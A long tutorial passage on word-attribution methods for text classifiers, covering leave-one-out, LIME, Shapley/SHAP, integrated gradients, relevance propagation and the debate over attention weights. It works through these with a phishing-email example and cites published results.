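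That mistake is easy to make when a model reasons before giving a label. Suppose it writes of the invented email, "It asks the reader to verify a password, which is typical of phishing". If the reasoning can receive attribution, it will probably get most of it. Holding the reasoning fixed and scoring only the email doesn't help much, because the reasoning already indicates the answer. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) found that, with the reasoning in view, the answer tokens had an average probability between 99.6% and 99.99% in four models. When the answer is that certain, deleting "password" from the email could hardly change the label's probability, even if the word led to all of the reasoning.

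One way around this is to trace the influence step by step. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter et al., 2026) divides the prompt, the reasoning and the answer into units such as sentences. It removes one unit at a time, measures the change in the log-probability of each later unit, and fits a linear model to the results. This could show that a sentence in the email led to a step in the reasoning, which in turn led to the label. The number of runs grows only linearly with the number of units. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces sources through conversations in a similar way. Ordinary attribution gave any score to fewer than 20% of the true sources two steps back from the text being explained, while step-by-step tracing kept this above 50%.

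Both approaches explain the reply the model gave, but not what it would have written about a different email. To learn that, the analyst has to delete "password", have the model reason again many times, and count the labels. This takes far more computation, but it comes closest to what the recipient of a misfiled email wants to know. Nguyen treats it as a separate question, so scores from this method shouldn't go in the same table as scores computed with the reasoning held fixed.

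### What to record with each explanation

A few lines beside the highlighted text are enough for someone else to repeat the explanation and read it correctly. For the invented email and a fine-tuned classifier, they might be:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Classifier | Name and version |
| Text it received | "Please verify your password by Friday", complete |
| Score and alternative | Phishing probability, 0.90, against "safe" |
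| Units | Words |
| Baseline | Deletion, one word at a time |
| Held fixed | Nothing |
| Eligible features | All six words |
| Generation process | None, a single pass |
| Result | "verify" 0.10, "password" 0.10, other words 0 |
| Known interaction | Deleting both words lowers the score by 0.80 |

For a prompted model, the analyst should also record the full prompt, the sampling settings and the reply. If the reply contains reasoning, the analyst should record whether they kept that reasoning or let the model write it again, and how many replies each score is based on.

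## Scoring words by removing them

Once someone has chosen the target score, the text units and the baseline, the most direct way to get an attribution is to remove words and run the classifier again. This needs only the classifier's output, so it works on a random forest, a fine-tuned BERT or a model behind a vendor's interface. Removal methods differ in which words they remove together and how they turn the results into one number per word. Even in the short email "Please verify your password by Friday", the score for "verify" can be 0.10 or 0.40 depending on the method.

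### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out removes one word, runs the classifier, and puts the word back before removing the next. If f(x) is the target score for the full text, then:

score of word i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

In the invented email, "verify" and "password" each score 0.10, and the other four words score 0. Scoring a text of n words takes n + 1 runs of the classifier, so this six-word email takes seven.

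Leave-one-out gives misleading scores when words are redundant, meaning that the model needs only one of them to reach the same output, as is nearly true of "verify" and "password". When the redundancy is complete, the words all score 0. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, use a toy model that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything", and 0 otherwise. If a review contains all three words, deleting any one of them leaves the output at 1, so leave-one-out gives every word a score of 0, including the three that the model uses.

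Ribeiro and colleagues ran into the same problem with product reviews. They trained simple classifiers that used at most ten words for any prediction, so they knew which words an explanation should include. A method that removed one word at a time did about as well as a gradient-based method when the classifier was a logistic regression. It did much worse on decision trees, where removing a single word often changed nothing. LIME, which removes many words at once, found over 90% of the right words for both kinds of classifier.

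### LIME

LIME makes thousands of damaged copies of a text and fits a linear model to the classifier's scores for them. Its default procedure for text has four steps:

1. Pick a random number of words to remove, from one to all of them, and then pick which ones. If a chosen word appears ten times, LIME deletes all ten.
2. Run the classifier on the damaged copy. Repeat until there are 5,000 copies.
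3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Select a limited number of words and fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's score from which of these words are present. The coefficients are the word scores.

The fit chooses an intercept b and a coefficient wᵢ for each word to minimise:

sum over copies of π × (f(copy) − b − sum of wᵢzᵢ)²

Here zᵢ is 1 if the copy contains word i and 0 if it doesn't, and π is the copy's weight:

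π = exp(−D² / 2ν²), where D = 1 − √(share of distinct words left)

The bandwidth ν is 0.25 by default. For the six-word email, a copy missing one word gets a weight of 0.94, a copy missing three gets 0.50, and a copy missing five gets 0.06.

The arithmetic is easier to follow with just the four versions that matter: both words, "verify" only, "password" only, and neither. If all four have equal weight, each coefficient is the average score with the word minus the average score without it. For "verify":

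(0.90 + 0.80) / 2 − (0.80 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.40

"Password" also gets 0.40, and the intercept is 0.25, so the linear model predicts 0.25 + 0.40 + 0.40 = 1.05 for the full email, which is impossible for a probability. The classifier's score rises steeply when one of the two words is present and only slightly more when both are, but the linear model adds 0.40 for each word. Its predictions are therefore 0.15 too high for the full email and for the version with neither word, and 0.15 too low for the versions with one.

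Weighting the fit towards the full email changes the coefficients. If the full email has a weight of 1, each version missing one word has 0.1, and the version missing both has 0.01, the coefficients fall to 0.15. They approach the leave-one-out score of 0.10 as the weights of the versions with missing words shrink, provided that the weight of the version missing both words shrinks fastest.

With all six words, default settings and unlimited samples, LIME's coefficients are about 0.31 each for "verify" and "password". The other four words get about 0.02 each, although they have no effect on the classifier. The linear model can't represent the redundancy between the two important words, so it spreads a little of the resulting error over the other four. A small LIME score is therefore weak evidence that a word has any effect.

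The scores also depend on the bandwidth, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it. In one of their examples, the word "came" counted against the prediction at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2. More reassuringly, they found that when the classifier is linear, LIME's score for a word is roughly proportional to the word's weight times its TF-IDF value, which is what the exact explanation would give. For the toy model with "food", LIME gave high scores to the three words that mattered, with "food" highest, and nearly zero to the others.

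### Variation between LIME runs

LIME picks its copies at random, so two runs on the same email give slightly different scores. In the simplified example with four equally weighted versions, the standard error of each coefficient is about 0.30 / √n for n random copies, or 0.03 with 100 copies and 0.004 with 5,000. Words whose true scores differ by more than this error will usually keep their order from run to run, but words in the middle of a long list may swap places.

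Longer texts need more copies. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME's scores settle as the number of copies grows, but the number needed to guarantee this grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words. At the default bandwidth, it also includes a factor of about 10⁶⁹, so the theorem gives no guarantee for 5,000 copies. LIME does far better in practice. Over 100 runs on a review with 35 distinct words, its scores matched the theoretical values well.

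*When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes LIME as popular "despite documented instability across repeated runs". Fixing the random seed makes a run repeatable but hides the variation. It is better to run LIME several times with different seeds and report the range of each score. If the top word changes between runs, the analyst needs more copies or larger text units.

Averages over many texts can look stable even when individual explanations are not. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, ran LIME with 30 seeds on three sets of 50 short texts and compared its rankings with words people highlighted. The uncertainty in the average score was only about 0.003, but that doesn't measure how much the explanation of a single email would change between runs.

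### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from a 1953 paper on game theory and were designed for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. In an attribution, the players are words and the payoff is the change in the target score. If v(S) is the classifier's score when only the words in the set S are present, the Shapley value of word i in a text of n words is:

φᵢ = sum over sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

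An easier way to picture this is to start with an empty text and add the words in a random order. Each word gets credit for the change in the score when it arrives, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. "Verify" arrives before "password" in half of the orders and raises the score from 0.10 to 0.80. In the other half, it arrives later and raises the score from 0.80 to 0.90. Its Shapley value is therefore:

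½ × 0.70 + ½ × 0.10 = 0.40

"Password" also gets 0.40, and the other words get 0. These scores add up to 0.80, exactly the difference between the model's output for the full email and its output with both words removed.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, give the main argument for using these values. They consider attributions that add one number per feature to a starting value, and they ask for three properties:

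- **Local accuracy:** the starting value and the scores add up to the model's actual output.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the input gets a score of 0.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every context, its score does not fall.

Only Shapley values have all three properties. Leave-one-out lacks local accuracy because its scores for the email add up to 0.20 instead of 0.80. The linear fit that predicted 1.05 also lacks it.

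The proof takes v(S) as given, though, so someone still has to define the score of a set of words when the others are absent. Lundberg and Lee define it as the model's average output over inputs that contain those words. Software usually approximates this by masking or replacing the missing words. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out that averaging over inputs consistent with the remaining features gives the same Shapley values as filling in the missing ones independently only if the features are independent. Words in an email are not independent, so two programs that handle missing words differently can both compute correct Shapley values and still disagree.

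Lundberg and Lee also showed that a linear fit like LIME's produces Shapley values if it uses the right weights. Their method, KernelSHAP, forces the fit to match the full and empty texts exactly and gives every other copy the weight:

(n − 1) / [ (number of sets with k words) × k × (n − k) ]

where k is the number of words left. In the six-word email, a copy with one word left gets 0.167, the same as a copy with one word missing, and a copy with three words left gets 0.028. In LIME, the copy with one word left counts only about a fifteenth as much as the copy with one missing. SHAP's results therefore depend much more on how the classifier treats almost empty texts, such as an email that consists only of the word "password".

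### Why the numbers differ

Each set of word scores also implies a prediction for every version of the email. For leave-one-out, the prediction is 0.90 minus the scores of the missing words.

| Version of the email | Classifier | Leave-one-out | Equally weighted fit | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both words | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| One of the two | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

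Leave-one-out is correct unless both words are removed, when it is off by 0.60. The Shapley values are correct for the full email and for the email without either word, but off by 0.30 when only one word is removed. The equally weighted fit is never exactly right, but it is never off by more than 0.15.

The scores measure different things. The leave-one-out score of 0.10 is how much the classifier's score would fall if the sender deleted "verify" and changed nothing else. The Shapley value of 0.40 is the word's fair share of a joint effect. Adding or deleting "verify" always changes this classifier's score by either 0.10 or 0.70, never by 0.40. LIME's score is the slope of the straight line that best fits a particular collection of damaged emails, and a different collection would give a different slope. Calling any of these numbers the importance of "verify" is ambiguous unless we also say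 what it measures.

The Shapley value and the equally weighted fit agree here only because there are two redundant words. Suppose an email contains "password", "passcode" and "PIN", and any one of them alone raises the phishing probability from 0.10 to 0.90. Leave-one-out gives each word 0, the equally weighted fit gives each 0.20, and Shapley gives each 0.27.

Disagreements like this are common in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which explanation is correct usually makes no sense without first choosing the properties an explanation should have.

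Leave-one-out is usually enough for a recipient who asks what single change would have made a difference. Shapley values suit a developer who wants to find every word that contributed, including redundant ones. In either case, it helps to also remove the top two or three words together, which takes only a few extra runs and would show that "verify" and "password" can substitute for each other.

### Long documents

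Computing exact Shapley values requires the classifier's score for every subset of the words. Six words have 64 subsets, 20 words have about a million, and the number of subsets for a 300-word email has 91 digits. For anything longer than a sentence or two, software has to sample subsets or group the words.

One way to sample is to draw random orders and average the credit each word gets. In the invented email, "verify" gets a credit of either 0.70 or 0.10 in each order, so the standard error after 100 orders is 0.03. A 300-word email takes about 300 model runs per order, or about 30,000 for 100 orders. One more decimal place of precision takes 100 times as many runs.

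KernelSHAP estimates all the scores together and needs fewer runs for similar accuracy. In CafGa, Boyle and colleagues use a version that makes at most 2n + 2,048 damaged copies of a text with n words, or 2,648 for a 300-word email. That is manageable for a fine-tuned BERT. For a prompted model, CafGa collects ten replies per copy, so the same explanation would need up to 26,480 replies, compared with 3,010 for leave-one-out.

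Grouping words reduces the number of runs much further. An email divided into eight parts, such as the subject, the signature and a few paragraphs, has only 256 subsets. Exact Shapley values then take 256 runs of a fine-tuned classifier, or 2,560 replies from a prompted one, with no error from sampling the subsets. However, the scores apply only to whole parts.

PartitionSHAP automatically groups words into a tree, with the whole text at the top. It divides the credit between the top two branches, then between the branches of each branch, and so on down to single words. According to SHAP's *Exact explainer* documentation, computing exact values on a balanced tree takes on the order of n² runs, compared with 2ⁿ for ordinary Shapley values. For 300 words, that is still roughly 90,000 runs. With fewer runs, according to SHAP's *Partition explainer* documentation, the method often leaves credit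 on a group instead of dividing it among the words. A reader who sees a whole phrase in one colour may then assume that every word in it contributed equally, although the software hasn't scored the words separately.

The tree can also change the scores. Suppose "password" is in the first half of an email and "passcode" and "PIN" are next to each other in the second half. PartitionSHAP first divides the 0.80 equally between the halves, so "password" gets 0.40 and the other two words get 0.20 each, even though all three have the same effect on the classifier. The SHAP documentation calls these scores Owen values, which are Shapley values for players in groups. A contributor on GitHub argues that they should be called Winter values, which allow groups within groups. Either way, they are not the Shapley values that most users expect from SHAP.

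### Prompted classifiers and TokenSHAP

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) scores the words in a prompt when the model returns only text, by measuring how much the reply changes when words are removed. It generates a reply to the full prompt, to each version with one word missing, and to a random sample of versions with more words missing. It then compares each reply with the original by the similarity of their TF-IDF values. A word's score is the average similarity for versions that contain the word, minus the average for versions that don't.

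That difference of averages is a Shapley value only in special cases. When computed over all subsets, it matches the equally weighted fit, which gave the three interchangeable words 0.20 each instead of 0.27. With few samples, it can be further off. If TokenSHAP used the phishing probability as its measure and tried only the six versions of the invented email with one word missing, "verify" would score 0.88 − 0.80 = 0.08. Although "please" has no effect, it would score 0.86 − 0.90 = −0.04, as if it were evidence of a safe email.

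In a test with random words inserted into prompts, TokenSHAP scored the real words higher than the inserted ones by 0.033 on average. Asking Llama 3 to rate the words gave a gap of 0.019. Random scores should have given a gap close to zero but gave 0.017, so the test seems too noisy to show much. Horovicz and Goldshmidt found that adding random versions of the prompt improved accuracy only once the sample covered about 40% of all subsets. For a prompt of 20 words, that would take over 400,000 replies.

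Text similarity is also a poor measure for classification. If a model answers only "Phishing Email" or "Safe Email", deleting "verify" could lower the probability of "Phishing Email" from 0.90 to 0.80 without changing the reply, so the word would seem to have no effect. Label probabilities, or label counts over repeated replies, are better target scores.

### Explainers trained in advance

A company that wants to explain every flagged email may find it impractical to run the model thousands of times for each one. It can instead train a second network to produce the explanations directly, so that most of the computation happens once, during training.

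*PLEX* (Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, 2025) trains a small network of this kind to imitate LIME or SHAP. First, one of these methods scores each word in 400 sentences per category. The network then takes the numbers that BERT computes for each word and for the marker that represents the whole text, and learns to adjust both so that their similarity matches the word's score. Explaining a new text takes one pass through the classifier and one through the small network.

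On short sentences, PLEX took 0.52 seconds, compared with 5.67 seconds for LIME or SHAP with only 256 damaged copies. Preparing the training scores took about one hour with LIME or three with SHAP, and training took another six hours. At those speeds, PLEX trained on LIME scores would have to explain about 5,000 short texts before it saved any time, or fewer if the alternative is LIME with its usual 5,000 copies.

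Rahulamathavan and colleagues report that PLEX has over 92% agreement with LIME and SHAP, but the figures for the most important words are lower. On an emotion classifier, PLEX and LIME chose the same top word nearly 80% of the time. The overlap fell to 55% for the top two words and about 50% for the top three. Agreement on whether a word counted for or against the category was much higher, at 98% for words with clearly non-zero SHAP scores on a depression classifier. Removing PLEX's top words lowered accuracy about as much as removing LIME's or SHAP's.

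Some of the disagreement may come from LIME itself, since two LIME runs don't always agree. Comparing repeated LIME runs would show how much agreement is possible. Even if PLEX imitated LIME perfectly, it would inherit LIME's faults, including the small scores LIME gives to irrelevant words. The test texts averaged 22 to 40 words, so it is unclear how well PLEX would work on a long email with a quoted thread.

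Learned masks explain a classifier without imitating it. *What You Read is What You Classify* (Berman, Merritt and colleagues, 2026) trains an explainer network to give each token a number between 0 and 1, and the software multiplies the token's embedding by that number. The classifier stays fixed while the explainer learns to meet four goals. The classifier should still find the right category with the mask on, it should be as unsure as possible with the mask inverted, the mask should leave little text visible, and neighbouring tokens should have similar values. The last goal produces connected passages instead of scattered words.

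The method was tested on DNA sequences, not ordinary text. The classifier had to identify the superkingdom (such as bacteria or viruses) and genus of the organism each sequence came from.

| Input | Superkingdom accuracy | Genus accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 99.1% | 71.7% |
| With the mask | 98.4% | 69.9% |
| With the mask inverted | 46.7% | 5.7% |
| With mask values rounded to 0 or 1 | 76.4% | 40.9% |

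The average mask value was 0.73, so the inverted mask hid far more of each sequence than the original mask did, which may explain part of the large drop in accuracy. A random mask that hid the same amount would have been a fairer comparison. Rounding the mask also reduced accuracy a lot, which means the classifier was still using tokens to which the mask gave low values. Someone who saw only the highlighted passages would miss some of what the classifier relied on.

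The explainer was much faster than LIME. LIME took an average of 26 seconds per sequence for each taxonomic level, so it would have taken months to process the 103,638 test sequences. The explainer took 15 hours and 40 minutes to train and then produced all the masks in 20 minutes. Unlike LIME, it needs access to the classifier's embeddings, so it can't explain a model that a vendor offers only through an interface.

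### Scores based on texts nobody would write

Every method that removes words runs the model on unnatural texts like "Please your by", so the explanation may describe behaviour that never occurs on real emails.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) shows how a company could hide a discriminatory classifier from a regulator who inspects it with LIME or SHAP. The company trains a detector to tell real inputs from the altered ones that these methods generate. Its system then uses the discriminatory classifier on real inputs and a harmless one on altered inputs.

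They tried this on three tables of personal or community data, including the records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. The hidden classifier for the defendants used only race. After the switch, LIME ranked a meaningless invented feature first for every defendant in the test set, and in one example the score for race went from −0.42 to 0. The disguised system still gave the same prediction as the racist classifier on every real test record.

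SHAP was harder to fool. With one invented feature, the attack removed the sensitive feature from first place for 84% to 100% of the test records, depending on the dataset. With two invented features, it succeeded for only about 70%. The systems designed to fool SHAP also made different decisions from the original classifier on 9% to 25% of real records.

Slack and colleagues did not test text, but damaged sentences are probably at least as easy to detect as altered table rows. Suppose the phishing classifier behaves normally on complete emails but, whenever words are missing, returns 0.90 if "Friday" is present and 0.10 if not. The full email still gets 0.90. Leave-one-out and Shapley would both give "Friday" a score of 0.80 and give "verify" and "password" 0.

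The attack matters most when someone outside the company has to rely on an explanation, since few developers try to deceive themselves. But an ordinary classifier can also behave oddly on broken text without anyone intending it. For example, missing words can bias it towards one category. A developer who sees a surprising word ranked at the top should first check whether it still matters in complete, natural sentences.

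One reply to the objection is to fill the gaps with sensible words. LIME-LLM uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to do this in each copy, leaving the other words unchanged. Half of the 20 copies are supposed to keep the original category and the other half to change it. Mihaila and colleagues measured how well each method ranked the words people had highlighted, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance.

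| Method | Film reviews | Hateful or offensive posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| PartitionSHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

These results don't settle whether LIME-LLM is more faithful, because agreement with human highlights measures plausibility. LIME-LLM also tends to mask words that seem important in advance, such as strong sentiment words, which could bring its scores closer to human opinion whatever the classifier does. LIME's scores of 0.336 and 0.255 are also strange because they are well below chance. Reversing its rankings would have given 0.664 and 0.745, better than LIME-LLM. Perhaps LIME was explaining the opposite category on those texts.

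Another reply is to average over many replacements. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, adapt leave-one-out to generated replies in this way. A token's score is:

log [ p(reply | full prompt) / p(reply | prompt with that token unknown) ]

They compute the lower probability by averaging over every token in the vocabulary, weighting each by the probability the model assigns it in that position. The prompt never has a gap, but words that are easy to guess from context still get low scores, as "stepping" and "stone" did with BERT's replacements.

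Other replies concern the attack itself. *SHLIME: Foiling adversarial attacks fooling SHAP and LIME* (2025) is one attempt at a defence. A simpler precaution is to use more than one method. Slack and colleagues found that systems built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, while those built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. A company that expected both methods could try to prepare for both, so an outside auditor should also test some edits that are hard to recognise as tests. For example, a system that switches its behaviour only on broken text would treat "Please confirm your password by Friday" as an ordinary email.

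## Scoring words from gradients and internal signals

Removal methods need only the classifier's output, but a long email can take thousands of runs. Anyone who runs a neural network on their own computer can also use the numbers inside it. The software used to train the network can calculate how strongly the target score depends on every number in every token's embedding. This takes one backward pass through the layers, whether the email has six words or 300.

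### From a gradient to one score per word

The gradient for a token is a list of derivatives, one for each number in its embedding (768 in BERT). Each derivative is the rate at which the target score would change if that number rose very slightly and everything else stayed the same. Poché and colleagues point out that a perturbation method would measure the same thing if its changes were infinitely small. Swapping one word for another is a much larger change, so the gradient may predict its effect badly.

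Readers want one score per token, not 768, and there are several ways to get it. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and the gradient happened to be the same for "refund" and "thanks":

| Word | Embedding | Gradient | Length of gradient | Mean of gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund | (2, 1) | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.2 |
| thanks | (1, 2) | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.5 |

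The length, also called the gradient norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives. It is never negative, so it measures how sensitive the score is to a token but not whether the token counts for or against the category. The sign of the mean isn't useful either, because it describes how the score would change if every number in the embedding rose by the same amount, which doesn't correspond to any change of word. Large positive and negative derivatives can also cancel out in the mean.

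Gradient times input multiplies each number in the embedding by its derivative and adds the results. For "refund", the sum is 2 × 0.3 + 1 × (−0.4) = 0.2. The sum estimates how much the score would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the score changes linearly. By this measure, "refund" supports the category and "thanks" counts against it, although a display of gradient lengths would colour them the same.

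A linear classifier's score changes in a straight line, so the product is exact. In the earlier billing example, the derivative for "invoice" is its weight, 1.7, and multiplying it by a count of 1 gives the same contribution as the sum did. Poché and colleagues' library uses the product by default.

### Flat regions and integrated gradients

Gradients describe the score only in the immediate neighbourhood of the input, which causes trouble when the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has a single input:

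f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0, even though x is the only input and raising it from 0 to 2 changed the output from 0 to 1.

Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over the whole route from a baseline x′ to the actual input x. The score for input number i is:

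(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

F is the target score, and α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In the example, as the input goes from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the change in input, 2, gives 1, which is the full change in output.

Software approximates the integral by adding up gradients at evenly spaced points. In this example, with five points (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0), two gradients are 1 and three are 0, so the estimate is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. With 25 points it is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000.

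Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, which means the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. If the approximated scores add up to something far from this difference, the calculation probably needs more points. For text, adding the 768 scores in each token's embedding gives one signed score per token without changing the total.

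The invented phishing email shows how the result relates to the removal methods. Let a and b be the amounts of "verify" and "password" present, from 0 to 1, and suppose the phishing score is:

0.10 + 0.70a + 0.70b − 0.60ab

This formula gives the right score for all four versions of the email. With both words fully present, the gradient for each is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10, the same as its leave-one-out score. Along the straight path from neither word to both, each gradient falls linearly from 0.70 to 0.10. Integrated gradients therefore give each word the average, 0.40, which is also its Shapley value.

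Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, where both baselines are 0 and the actual values are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the input with the value 1, because it sets the output at every point along the route from the baseline. Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other seems somewhat subjective.

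They prove that the straight route is the only single route that always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values. Sarpong and Commey note that proofs like this one consider only a kind of method chosen in advance. Such proofs give a reason for choosing the straight route, but they don't show that the recipient of a misfiled email wants to know about a route at all.

### What the baseline changes

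For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline in which every embedding is all zeros. No real text has such embeddings, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is a natural way to represent no information. They also recommend checking that the model's score for the baseline is near zero. If a classifier gives an email a phishing score of 0.90 and the baseline 0.60, the word scores add up to only 0.30 and leave the other 0.60 unexplained. The record should therefore include the baseline's score.

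The points between the baseline and the email are also artificial. Halfway along, every embedding is half its normal size and may not match any word. Nguyen cites two variants of integrated gradients that take other routes, and the word scores change with the route. So integrated gradients is open to the same objection as removal methods, that it runs the classifier on inputs nobody would write, although its strange inputs are harder to see.

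The method can still reveal useful oddities. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a classifier that predicts what type of answer a question needs. As expected, "how many" counted as evidence for a numeric answer. But in "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish ?", the name "charles" counted as evidence for a yes-or-no answer. A developer would want to check how often that name appears in the training questions, and with which labels.

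### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the logit and divides it among the numbers in the layer below, then divides each share again, until it reaches the token embeddings. The shares are called relevance, and in principle their total stays the same in every layer.

Most steps divide relevance in proportion to what each input contributed. If two inputs contributed 3 and −1 to a sum of 2, and that sum has a relevance of 2, the inputs receive 3 and −1. In general:

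relevance of input i = sum over outputs j of (wⱼᵢxᵢ / (zⱼ + ε)) × relevance of j

Here wⱼᵢxᵢ is what input i contributed to output j, and zⱼ is the whole sum. The small number ε keeps the shares from becoming enormous when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. When a step has one input and one output, such as an activation function, the input receives all of the output's relevance.

Constants in the network can also receive relevance. In the earlier example with x = 2, max(0, 1 − x) is 0, so the constant 1 contributes the entire output. The rule above therefore gives all the relevance to the constant and none to x, which also gets nothing from a plain gradient. Some versions instead divide the constants' relevance among the inputs.

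Transformers also contain operations that don't fit the basic rule. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, worked out rules for three of them:

- **Softmax.** This turns raw attention scores into weights that add up to 1. Input i receives xᵢ × (Rᵢ − sᵢ × sum of all Rⱼ), where xᵢ is the raw score, sᵢ is the resulting weight, and R is the relevance arriving from above. Even if all the raw scores were 0, the weights would be equal shares and not zeros, so some of the relevance belongs to no input and goes to a constant.
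- **Multiplying attention weights by token information.** The output depends equally on both factors, so each gets half of the relevance. This is also the Shapley value for a product when the baseline is zero.
- **Normalization.** These layers rescale the numbers to a standard size. Applying the usual approximation here would lose about 99% of the relevance to a constant, so AttnLRP treats the scaling factor as fixed and passes the relevance through unchanged.

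Because constants absorb some relevance, the token scores may not add up exactly to the logit. Earlier versions for transformers simplified the calculation more. Achtibat and colleagues mainly compare their method with one that blocks relevance at the softmax and so leaves out whatever determined the attention weights. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations also skipped the fully connected blocks between the attention layers.

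Achtibat and colleagues tested their version, AttnLRP, on film reviews classified by LLaMa 2-7b. They compared how fast the output changed when they replaced the highest-scoring tokens first versus the lowest-scoring first. AttnLRP scored 2.50 on this measure, the earlier LRP version 1.72, integrated gradients 1.23, gradient times input 0.12, and random scores about 0. They attribute the poor result for gradient times input to noise that builds up as derivatives pass through many layers.

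In another test, models answered questions whose answers appeared in a passage. The token AttnLRP scored highest fell within the answer 96% of the time for Mixtral 8x7b and 94% for Flan-T5-XL. For integrated gradients, the figures were 68% and 10%. The test assumes that a model relies only on the answer's own words, which isn't quite true, but the drop from 68% to 10% suggests that a method that works on one model may fail on another.

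AttnLRP also scores every internal neuron. Achtibat and colleagues used these scores to find a neuron linked to cold in a small model that completed "Ice bears live in the" with "Arctic". When they switched it off and strongly activated a neuron linked to sweets, the model's completion placed the bears in a candy store. Changing neurons and observing the output checks an internal score more directly than looking at coloured words.

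One objection to LRP is that its scores depend on how a network is built, not only on what it computes. A simplified version of an example from Sundararajan and colleagues has two nonnegative inputs, x = 3 and y = 1. One network computes max(0, x − 1 − y). Another computes max(0, x − 1), subtracts y, and replaces any negative result with 0. The two networks always give the same output, which here is 1. If constants receive no share of the score, LRP gives x and y scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated gradients give 1.5 and −0.5 in both.

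This may not matter much to a developer explaining a single classifier. It matters more when comparing explanations from two classifiers, because a difference in scores could come from how the networks are wired.

### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights look like an explanation because they are positive and add up to 1, and the model has already computed one for each token. For several years, researchers often displayed them as though they showed which words had produced a prediction.

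Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on recurrent networks, an older type that reads text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. They first compared the attention weights with gradients and leave-one-out scores, using a rank correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation with gradients was about 0.37 for film reviews, and only 0.08 and 0.13 for the two categories of newsgroup posts on baseball and hockey. Gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed much better with each other than with attention.

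They then shuffled the weights at random, which often barely changed the output. For each text, they also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights were highest on "waste" and the new ones on "was", but the prediction was the same. Jain and Wallace therefore argue that it is misleading to highlight "waste" as the reason. Moving the attention did change the output in some cases, such as medical notes on diabetic patients, where a few words were enough to identify the diagnosis.

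They suspect that the layers below attention cause the problem. By the time attention is applied, the numbers at the position of "was" may also carry information from "waste" and the rest of the review, so a weight on that position is not a weight on the word alone. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65 for both the reviews and the newsgroup posts.

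In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found Jain and Wallace's correlation results convincing, but not their evidence from altered attention weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computed them and chosen new ones separately for each text, without requiring a trained model to produce them. Film reviews averaged 179 tokens, which left a great deal of freedom in choosing the weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

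In their own tests, they first checked whether attention helped at all by training networks that had to weight every position equally. On the newsgroup posts, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy for one category, fell only from 0.942 to 0.934. Shuffling weights that the network hardly needs can't show much about attention in general, so they dropped that dataset.

Next, they trained complete networks to copy the original predictions while using different attention. This worked, but the new weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found. To test whether the new weights were as informative as the originals, they gave each set to a simple network that processed every word without its context.

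| Weights given to the simple network | F1, film reviews | F1, diabetes notes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.888 | 0.699 |
| From the original recurrent network | 0.905 | 0.753 |
| From the network trained to differ | 0.700 | 0.503 |

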